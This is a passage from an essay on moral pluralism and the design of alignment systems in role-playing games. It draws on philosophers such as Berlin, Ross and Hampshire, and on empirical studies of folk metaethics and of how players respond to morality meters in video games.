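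On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, which fits the example well, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Suppose a reasonable person may give mercy any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A ranks higher at some of these weights and B at others, so the two are on a par. The loaf improves A at every weight in the range, but B is still better if *w* is below about 0.49. C is worse than both throughout the range, so nobody may reasonably prefer it. A single number line cannot represent the relation between A and B, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

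### Can evil be fixed where the good cannot?

Because C consistently comes last, a designer may be able to define Evil in advance and leave the better acts unranked, but last place alone does not make an act evil. Suppose the third option were to leave the goblin tied up near the village and hope that somebody finds it, with a score of 1 for mercy and 1 for faith. Its total would be 1 at every weight, and it would always come last unless one of the two values had no weight. Since this act would be half-hearted but hardly evil, the designer needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking to classify C as Evil.

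C is also an unusually easy case because it fails on both values, whereas many atrocities serve some value. Suppose the thief tortures a raider to death to keep an oath he swore to his dying brother. If this raises his faith score to 2, his total is 2 − 2*w*, which is higher than A's when *w* is below 0.25. A referee who cared enough about promises would then have to rank torture above mercy. The designer can prevent this by ruling that no amount of good faith makes up for torture, but that is a further moral judgment that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

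Stuart Hampshire, a philosopher who had interrogated leading Nazis, gave a reason to think people could agree on such judgments. He thought that people with different ways of life admire very different things but all recognise certain great evils, such as murder, enslavement, starvation and torture. His book *Innocence and Experience* (1989) examined whether a universal ethics could be based on a minimal conception of justice, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Stuart Newton Hampshire*.

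Berlin held a similar view. First Things' *The One and the Many* quotes him saying that moral principles are "many but not infinitely many" and must lie within "the human horizon", the limit of what people can understand in one another. His examples of conduct beyond it include worshipping wood only because it is wood, and sticking pins into people only because piercing a resilient surface is pleasant. But we can understand conduct without accepting it. A guard who tortures a prisoner for information is well within the horizon, because anyone can understand what he wants.

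A designer should therefore base the category instead on the core of shared values that Berlin also believed in. He used this core to explain why people agree that "slavery or ritual murder or Nazi gas chambers" are wrong.

People can agree about which harms are great evils and still disagree about which acts are evil. People in slave-owning societies knew that slavery was terrible to suffer, and dreaded it for themselves, but many still thought it acceptable to enslave others. A druid who sacrifices a captive for rain may accept that ritual murder is wrong but deny that his sacrifice is murder. A realist can reply that the slave owners and the druid are mistaken, and may well be right, but then the designer is relying on a moral fact and not on what every way of life recognises.

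People who agree that torture is evil may still disagree about whether the villagers torture the goblin by keeping it hooded for a night or leaving it without food for two days. Accounts that require evil acts to involve serious or extreme harm don't set an exact threshold. Choosing one is like choosing *w*, but usually matters less, because a small change in the threshold affects the verdict only on acts near it.

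Cases that set one great evil against another are harder. Suppose the raiders will burn thirty captives at dawn, and the party can find them in time only by torturing the goblin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross thought that avoiding harm is more pressing than doing good, "except when the evil is very substantially outweighed by the good". Saving thirty lives might meet that condition, and saving three might not. Berlin thought that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, but the party can't avoid them here. An absolute ban on torture would settle the matter, but while some people would defend it even if the thirty captives died, others would find it monstrous.

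### Law or good

The grid of nine alignments is a limited form of pluralism, because no rule converts a position on one scale into a position on the other. The referee could call releasing the goblin very good but not very lawful, and handing it over very lawful but less good, without deciding which is better overall.

In *First Edition Advanced Dungeons & Dragons Character Creation*, Young gives the example of a commander who orders a character to kill someone who may be innocent. A lawful neutral character will almost always obey and a neutral good one will almost always refuse, but a lawful good character has to choose between law and good. Young thinks characters in the corners of the alignment grid face such choices constantly, and that if an alignment seems easy to play, the referee has failed to respond properly to the character's choices.

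His other example is an order to detain and torture an enemy indefinitely. A chaotic evil character has to choose between his cruelty and his dislike of taking orders. This conflict is not a moral dilemma as pluralists understand it, because his cruelty gives him no moral reason to obey.

The grid is also less pluralistic than it looks, because each axis combines several values into one position. Mercy to a raider and protection for the people he may rob next both count as good. If they conflict, the referee has the same problem of deciding how much weight to give each, even within a single axis.

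### When every option costs the paladin her powers

The third-edition rules for paladins give good some priority over law. A paladin loses her powers if she willfully commits a single evil act, but she loses them for violating her code only if the violation is gross. In Young's example, the paladin could probably refuse the order and keep her powers, because disobeying one commander to protect someone who may be innocent is hardly a gross violation.

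Some referees design situations in which a paladin loses her powers whatever she does. The usual model is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and will have both killed if she refuses. In a game, a necromancer might order the paladin to kill one of two prisoners and threaten to kill both if she does not.

The same value, a prisoner's life, is at stake on both sides of this dilemma, so it does not depend on pluralism. The rules may also allow a way out. If the paladin refuses, she kills nobody, though the necromancer kills the prisoners. Ross thought that killing one person to keep another alive is not generally justifiable, and a referee who agrees can let her refuse without penalty. Card's original definition of evil also requires culpability, and the paladin is not culpable for deaths she could prevent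 only by murder.

Conflicting promises are harder to escape, because doing nothing may break both. Suppose the paladin has sworn to defend both a bridge and a hospital, and enemies unexpectedly attack both at once. Jean-Paul Sartre's student faces a similar choice between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. On Ross's view, the paladin has only one actual duty, the one with the stronger claim. If she fulfils it, she has done nothing wrong overall, although the other promise still counts. Williams thought that some conflicts have no rational resolution, so there may be no stronger claim for her to find.

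On either view, it would be unfair to blame her just because she could not keep both promises. She might deserve blame for making them carelessly, or for choosing the bridge because it offered more glory. Ross also pointed out that a person can do the wrong act without deserving blame, if she had good reason to think it was right. This matters in a game because the referee knows things the players do not. The referee may know that the hospital is empty, but should not blame a paladin who had no way to find out.

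A referee could still take away a paladin's powers without blaming her for breaking an oath. The group might agree beforehand that her magic depends on an unbroken oath, as a warranty depends on an unbroken seal. The player would then be accepting a known risk, though she has little choice if the referee sets up a situation in which every option breaks the oath. The third edition of Dungeons & Dragons lets a fallen paladin recover her powers by atoning. If she broke an oath for good reasons, it would make more sense for her to atone by helping the people she let down than by doing penance for a sin.

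In the fourth edition, a paladin can no longer lose her powers. In the fifth, she chooses one of several oaths, which prioritise different values. The Oath of Redemption favours mercy, while the Oath of Vengeance includes "Fight the Greater Evil" and "No Mercy for the Wicked". A player who picks an oath in effect chooses some of the weights for her own character without imposing them on everyone else's. But "Fight the Greater Evil" helps only if the player can tell which evil is greater.

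### One axis, several axes or a floor

A designer who accepts pluralism could keep a single axis, use several, or define a floor, which is a list of acts that count as Evil that leaves all other acts unranked.

| Design | What the designer has to decide | Releasing the goblin (A) or handing it over (B) | Torturing it for fun (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | How much each value counts | One ranks higher, or they tie | Ranks last |
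| Several axes | Which values to include | Each is better on one axis | Scores lowest on both axes |
| A floor | Which acts are Evil whatever else they achieve | Neither is Evil, and neither ranks higher | Evil |

A single axis is the easiest to connect to a spell or a sword, because the rules can refer to one number. It also lets a character offset an atrocity with enough small kindnesses, unless the designer adds a rule against it. Many pluralists would welcome that rule because they doubt that any amount of a lesser value can make up for the loss of certain greater values.

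Several moral axes preserve more information than one. Pendragon's thirteen pairs of traits can describe a knight as generous, brave and cruel without giving him an overall score. But if a holy sword is supposed to burn evil knights, the designer still has to specify which traits make a knight evil and how much generosity, if any, excuses cruelty.

With a floor, the designer does not have to choose *w*, and the paladin loses her powers only for acts on the list. She and the cleric can disagree about whether to release the goblin or hand it over without either defending something Evil. The group still has to decide what counts as torture and whether saving thirty lives could ever justify it. Hampshire, who denied that people could reach moral harmony, thought opposing sides could accept an outcome peacefully only if they trusted the procedure that produced it. The group could apply this idea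 by hearing the paladin's player before the referee rules.

However, a floor gives players much less guidance than nine alignments do. It could not help a player decide how a stingy but harmless merchant would treat a beggar, and the current rules use alignment mainly to guide such decisions.

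## Do players treat a game's moral score as a moral judgement?

A designer can define Evil as a game category without claiming that everything in it is morally evil, but players may not make that distinction. Psychologists have asked ordinary people whether moral claims are objectively true, and games researchers have studied what people do when a computer game scores their choices as good or evil. Both kinds of research bear on how players understand the label.

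### Are ordinary people realists?

Philosophers have usually assumed that ordinary people are objectivists about morality. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, tested this on fifty Princeton undergraduates. The students rated their agreement with 26 statements about morality, science, social conventions and taste, and marked each one as true, false or an opinion. Goodwin and Darley then told each student that someone else had disagreed about a few statements on which the student had a strong view, and asked whether the other person was mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. Calling a statement true and the other person mistaken scored 3, the most objectivist score. Calling it an opinion and saying that neither person need be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2.

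Moral statements averaged 2.56, below scientific ones (2.91) but above conventions (2.00) and taste (1.34). The answers depended heavily on the issue. Students agreed strongly that it is bad to open fire on a crowd and good to give anonymously to charity, but 68 percent called the first claim true and only 36 percent the second. On average, students leaned towards agreeing that abortion is permissible, but only 2 percent called that claim true. Only 13 of the 50 students put all their moral statements in the same category.

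Calling a statement true is weak evidence of realism. At least 80 percent of the same students marked statements about red lights and driving on the left as true, although people invented the rules of the road. Once Goodwin and Darley controlled for how strongly the students agreed with each statement, the difference between moral and conventional statements was no longer reliable. A player who says it is true that a vampire is Evil may mean only that the game's rules make it so, just as the rules of chess make a position checkmate.

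The question about disagreement has a different flaw. If two people from the same society disagree, a cultural relativist will also say that the one who departs from their society's code is mistaken. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, therefore also asked about disagreement between people from different cultures. Another question was whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or an exclamation. Before asking these questions, they explained the difference between moral and metaethical claims and tested whether participants understood it.

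Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 students and online workers and analysed the answers of 117, after removing people who had rushed or failed the checks. Of the replies about morality in general, 77 percent were anti-realist, as were 89 percent of those about particular issues. Nobody was consistently a realist. 72 percent gave an anti-realist answer even when asked whether men who violently punish their children are cruel. They then rescored the replies about particular issues in the older way, which counts a reply as realist if it says that one of two people in the same culture who disagree is wrong. This raised the realist share from 11 to 40 percent.

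The older scoring probably exaggerated realism, but the newer design may exaggerate anti-realism. Most of its questions offered four anti-realist answers and two realist ones, so someone choosing at random would pick an anti-realist answer two-thirds of the time. The issues it covered included immigration, the death penalty and adultery, but not murder or rape.

### Stabbing a stranger

In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues found that people became more relativist as they considered more distant ways of life. In one of their cases, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. An American thinks this is wrong, but someone else disagrees: another American, a member of an Amazonian warrior tribe, or an alien whose species wants to turn everything into pentagons. Participants were least inclined to say that one of the two must be mistaken when the American and the alien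 disagreed.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants were excusing the alien because they thought it had misunderstood the stabbing. They repeated the experiment with 615 adults and got the same pattern, and participants also doubted that the alien knew people dislike being stabbed. In a later version with 238 adults, they specified what the alien knew. When it felt no pain itself but understood that people find being stabbed undesirable, 70 percent of participants said only the American was right. When it did not understand this, 48 percent did.

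Injustice also made a large difference. In a final experiment with 254 people, a man from the tribe suffocates his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive. Ninety-two percent accepted that this was wrong independently of any culture's norms, compared with 37 percent when the child was dying of a contagious disease. Some participants may have agreed that the killing was wrong without thinking much about the clause on norms. Even so, Pölzler and Wright would probably have found more realists if they had asked about worse crimes.

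It is also unclear how many people understand such questions as philosophers do. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) reread 100 explanations that Goodwin and Darley's students had given for the disagreements. Only about 41 percent clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. Among the rest, one student suggested that the other person might be thinking of shooting to protect somebody. Goodwin and Darley had excluded just seven answers for this sort of reason. Only one author coded the answers for the new percentages, but such misunderstandings affect surveys that favour anti-realism as much as those that favour realism.

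To avoid explicit questions, Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2021), in *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, timed 213 people as they sorted words, on the theory that people sort faster when two categories they associate share a key. By this measure, participants tied morality more closely to taste and convention than to science. But this may not reflect their views about objectivity, because "being honest" and "being polite" are more like each other than either is like "conducting measurements".

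People may also have social reasons for how they talk about moral objectivity. In five studies reported in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathetic, and objectivists as more serious about morality. When asked to answer in whatever way would impress someone, participants gave different answers depending on whether that person shared their moral view. Merely telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory.

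A designer can't assume that players share a metaethical view, or that one player holds the same view about every act. The same person may treat a rulebook's verdict on lying to a guard as a convention of the game, but its verdict on torture as a claim that can be correct or mistaken.

### Good first, evil second

Peter Molyneux, the designer of *Fable*, complained that his team had spent years on the evil side of the game and only ten percent of people had played that side. Lange (2014), in *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, surveyed 1,067 players about games with moral choices. Among those who usually play a game only once, 59 percent play a good character, 5 percent play an evil one, and most of the rest decide case by case. About two-thirds of these one-time players said they always or usually do in the game what they would do in life.

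Among people who replay games, only 9 percent play an evil character the first time through, but 49 percent do the second time. One respondent described their second character as "the chaotic evil backstabber".

Lange recruited her respondents through Twitter, Reddit and a blog, and 88 percent were men. Only 1 percent said they don't finish games, although most people who start a long game never finish it. She warns that the sample may not represent players in general, and it can't show whether people play as they claim to.

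In a study published in 2012, Andrew Weaver and Nicky Lewis recorded 75 people playing the opening of Fallout 3, a game set after a nuclear war. Most treated its characters much as they would treat real people. Those who behaved badly felt guiltier but enjoyed the game no less. This supports what Lange's respondents said about themselves, though people may behave better than usual when they are starting an unfamiliar game and researchers are recording them.

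In the same year, Sven Joeckel, Nicholas Bowman and Leyla Dogruel tested whether moral intuition or the game guides such decisions. Players tended to avoid violating the moral values that mattered most to them, and chose almost at random when a value mattered little to them. This pattern might change in a game where the moral option makes the player lose.

None of this shows that players accept the game's verdicts. One player may spare a villager because she dislikes hurting people, and would do so without a score, while another may spare him only for the points. *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?* (2023) argues that moral choices in computer games are mostly a way of locking and unlocking content. Lange's respondents complained that the superhero game inFamous gives its strongest powers to players who are wholly good or wholly evil. A player who picks every Good option to get those powers has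 not made a moral judgement.

Refusals are better evidence of moral judgement. In Lange's survey, 43 percent of respondents had refused to commit an act because it was too vile, such as killing the little girls in BioShock. Several named the torture scene in Grand Theft Auto V, even though the game requires players to complete it to continue the story and never offers it as a moral choice. But 56 percent had never refused anything, and 31 percent had never felt guilty about an act in a game.

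### A meter that rewards kicking the dog

To isolate the effect of a moral score, researchers need to change the score while keeping the story the same. Formosa, Ryan and colleagues did this in *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (2022), using their own game, *The Great Fire*. The player is Frankie, a cinema usher in a small Australian town in the 1940s who has to deal with a vengeful psychopath called Harry. An on-screen meter runs from 100 Evil to 100 Good, and each option in seven major choices carries a label worth 15 points.

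The game has two versions. One meter follows most people's moral intuitions, and the other reverses every label.

| Option | Intuitive meter | Reversed meter |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a wallet lying on the ground | Evil | Good |
| Kick a harmless dog | Evil | Good |
| Pick heads in a coin toss | Good | Evil |
| Trip a man to steal his wallet | Evil | Good |
| Pull a lever, so that one child dies instead of three | Good | Evil |
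| Kick away a chair and hang one man to save three people | Evil | Good |
| Shoot Harry after his capture | Evil | Good |

The coin toss has no moral content, so the researchers arbitrarily counted heads as the intuitive choice. In a separate test, 42 students played without a meter. Most chose the intuitive option every time except in the hanging, where they split evenly.

The labels influenced what people did. In an experiment with 89 participants, those with the intuitive meter made more of the intuitive choices overall than those with the reversed one. But a participant might have followed a label because she trusted the designers' moral views, wanted a high score, or took the label as a hint about how the story would go.

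Formosa and colleagues explored these reasons by interviewing 25 other students, 12 of whom had used the intuitive meter and 13 the reversed one. The students' attitudes to the meter varied with the situation and changed during play. Those with the intuitive meter were more inclined to treat it as a moral guide that made them reflect, and those with the reversed meter to treat it as a score.

The reversed meter sharply separates the game's category of Evil from moral evil, and the students seem to have noticed. They had their own view of kicking dogs and used it to judge the meter, much as readers resist a narrator who praises a murder. But the label still affected some choices, so players can recognise that a verdict is strange and still be influenced by it.

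The interviews are limited because the game lasts half an hour, all the participants were students, and people often don't know what influenced them. Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?* quotes Malcolm Ryan, one of the researchers, on measuring players' blink rate, which can indicate how deeply they are thinking. Blink rate could help show whether a player has considered a choice or only read the label, but not what she concluded.

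### Does a score leave anything to judge?

Miguel Sicart, a games scholar, thinks that when a game scores morality, players no longer need to think morally. Once the designers have decided which option is good, the player only has to choose which score to raise, which is a problem of strategy. Sicart criticised *Fable* along these lines in *The Ethics of Computer Games* (2009). He later distinguished reactive players, who treat a game as a system to optimise, from reflective players, who respond to what their choices mean.

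His argument works well against games that combine all of a player's actions into one score. Formosa and colleagues quote the complaint that Fallout 3 seems to let a player "make up for mass murder by piling water bottles on beggars". A player who hands out water for that reason is thinking about the score rather than the people they killed.

But the argument holds only if players accept the score. A player can see "+15 Good" beside the option to kick the dog and still choose not to kick it. Sicart himself thinks that a clash between a game's system and its story, which he calls "ethical cognitive friction", can lead players to question the system. Karen Schrier, another games researcher, defends even crude meters because they show players the game's values and so give them something to reflect on.

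Sicart's objection is also weaker for tabletop games than for video games, because tabletop rules leave some judgements to the referee, and the paladin's player can argue with a ruling before it takes effect.

### Clear values and where they belong

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen values the clarity that Sicart distrusts. In ordinary life, people care about many conflicting things and struggle to tell how well they are doing. A game specifies what to pursue, and its points show whether the player has succeeded. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Nguyen treats this clarity as a relief and a pleasure. Players adopt a goal for an evening, pursue it wholeheartedly and then drop it.

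He worries about people who expect the same clarity elsewhere. He uses the term "value capture" for what happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified measure of them, and starts to pursue the measure instead. Someone might buy a step counter for her health and end up walking on a sprained ankle to reach ten thousand steps.

Alignment simplifies morality in a similar way, so after years of fighting goblins a player could conceivably become more willing to divide real people into the good and the wicked. The surveys of players did not measure this, and mostly found that people bring their ordinary morality into the game. Step counts and exam grades also affect people throughout the day and carry real rewards, whereas most players put their character sheets away when the session ends. Nguyen's worry seems more serious for a group that already talks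 about some real people the way the older rulebooks described orcs.

### Playing someone else

A stated code also helps people play characters unlike themselves, an advantage these criticisms leave out. Lange, who enjoys playing villains, says that she knows she is not her avatar and likes to see the results of choices she would never make. A written alignment gives such a player something to consult besides her own conscience. If she plays a priest of a cruel god, she can base his choices on his creed, and the other players will know that they don't reflect her own morals.

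Some of Lange's figures fit this defence. Of the 63 men in her survey who played a man the first time and a woman the second, 65 percent made the woman evil. Of the 166 who played a man both times, 44 percent made the second man evil. Men may find it easier to give different morals to a character who is plainly somebody else. But they chose their own characters, so those who wanted a change may have changed both gender and morals.

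Jennifer Cole Wright, who conducted the survey with Pölzler, has also studied whether role-playing improves moral reasoning. She, Daniel Weissglass and Vanessa Casey had twelve students play six sessions of a modified Dungeons & Dragons, and in 2020 they reported gains on a test of moral reasoning. In a group that small, two or three students who improve a great deal can raise the average. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence of how big the effect would be among players in general.

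The study also cannot show that alignment improved players' moral reasoning. People who play Dungeons & Dragons together also argue about plans, speak for their characters and live with the consequences of their decisions for weeks, any of which might improve their reasoning. To isolate the effect of alignment, researchers would need a second group that played the same adventures without it. A test of moral reasoning also measures how people think about dilemmas, and a change in their thinking may not change how they treat others.

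### When the label supplies the opinion

Players seem able to tell a game's "Evil" label from moral evil when the label conflicts with a firm opinion they already hold, as nearly everyone does about kicking a dog. When the label matches a player's opinion, she has no reason to notice the difference. Confusion is probably most likely on questions few people have thought about, such as what they owe a captive goblin, because a player with no settled opinion may take hers from the label.

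A researcher could test this with the goblin. Two groups of players would read the same description of the abandoned camp, but only one group would learn that the rules classify the captive goblin as Evil. Since that label might reasonably make the goblin seem more dangerous, both groups would also learn that it will harm nobody if the party lets it go. Both would then say whether killing it is wrong. If the players who saw the label were more likely to approve of the killing, they would probably be treating Evil as a moral judgement.
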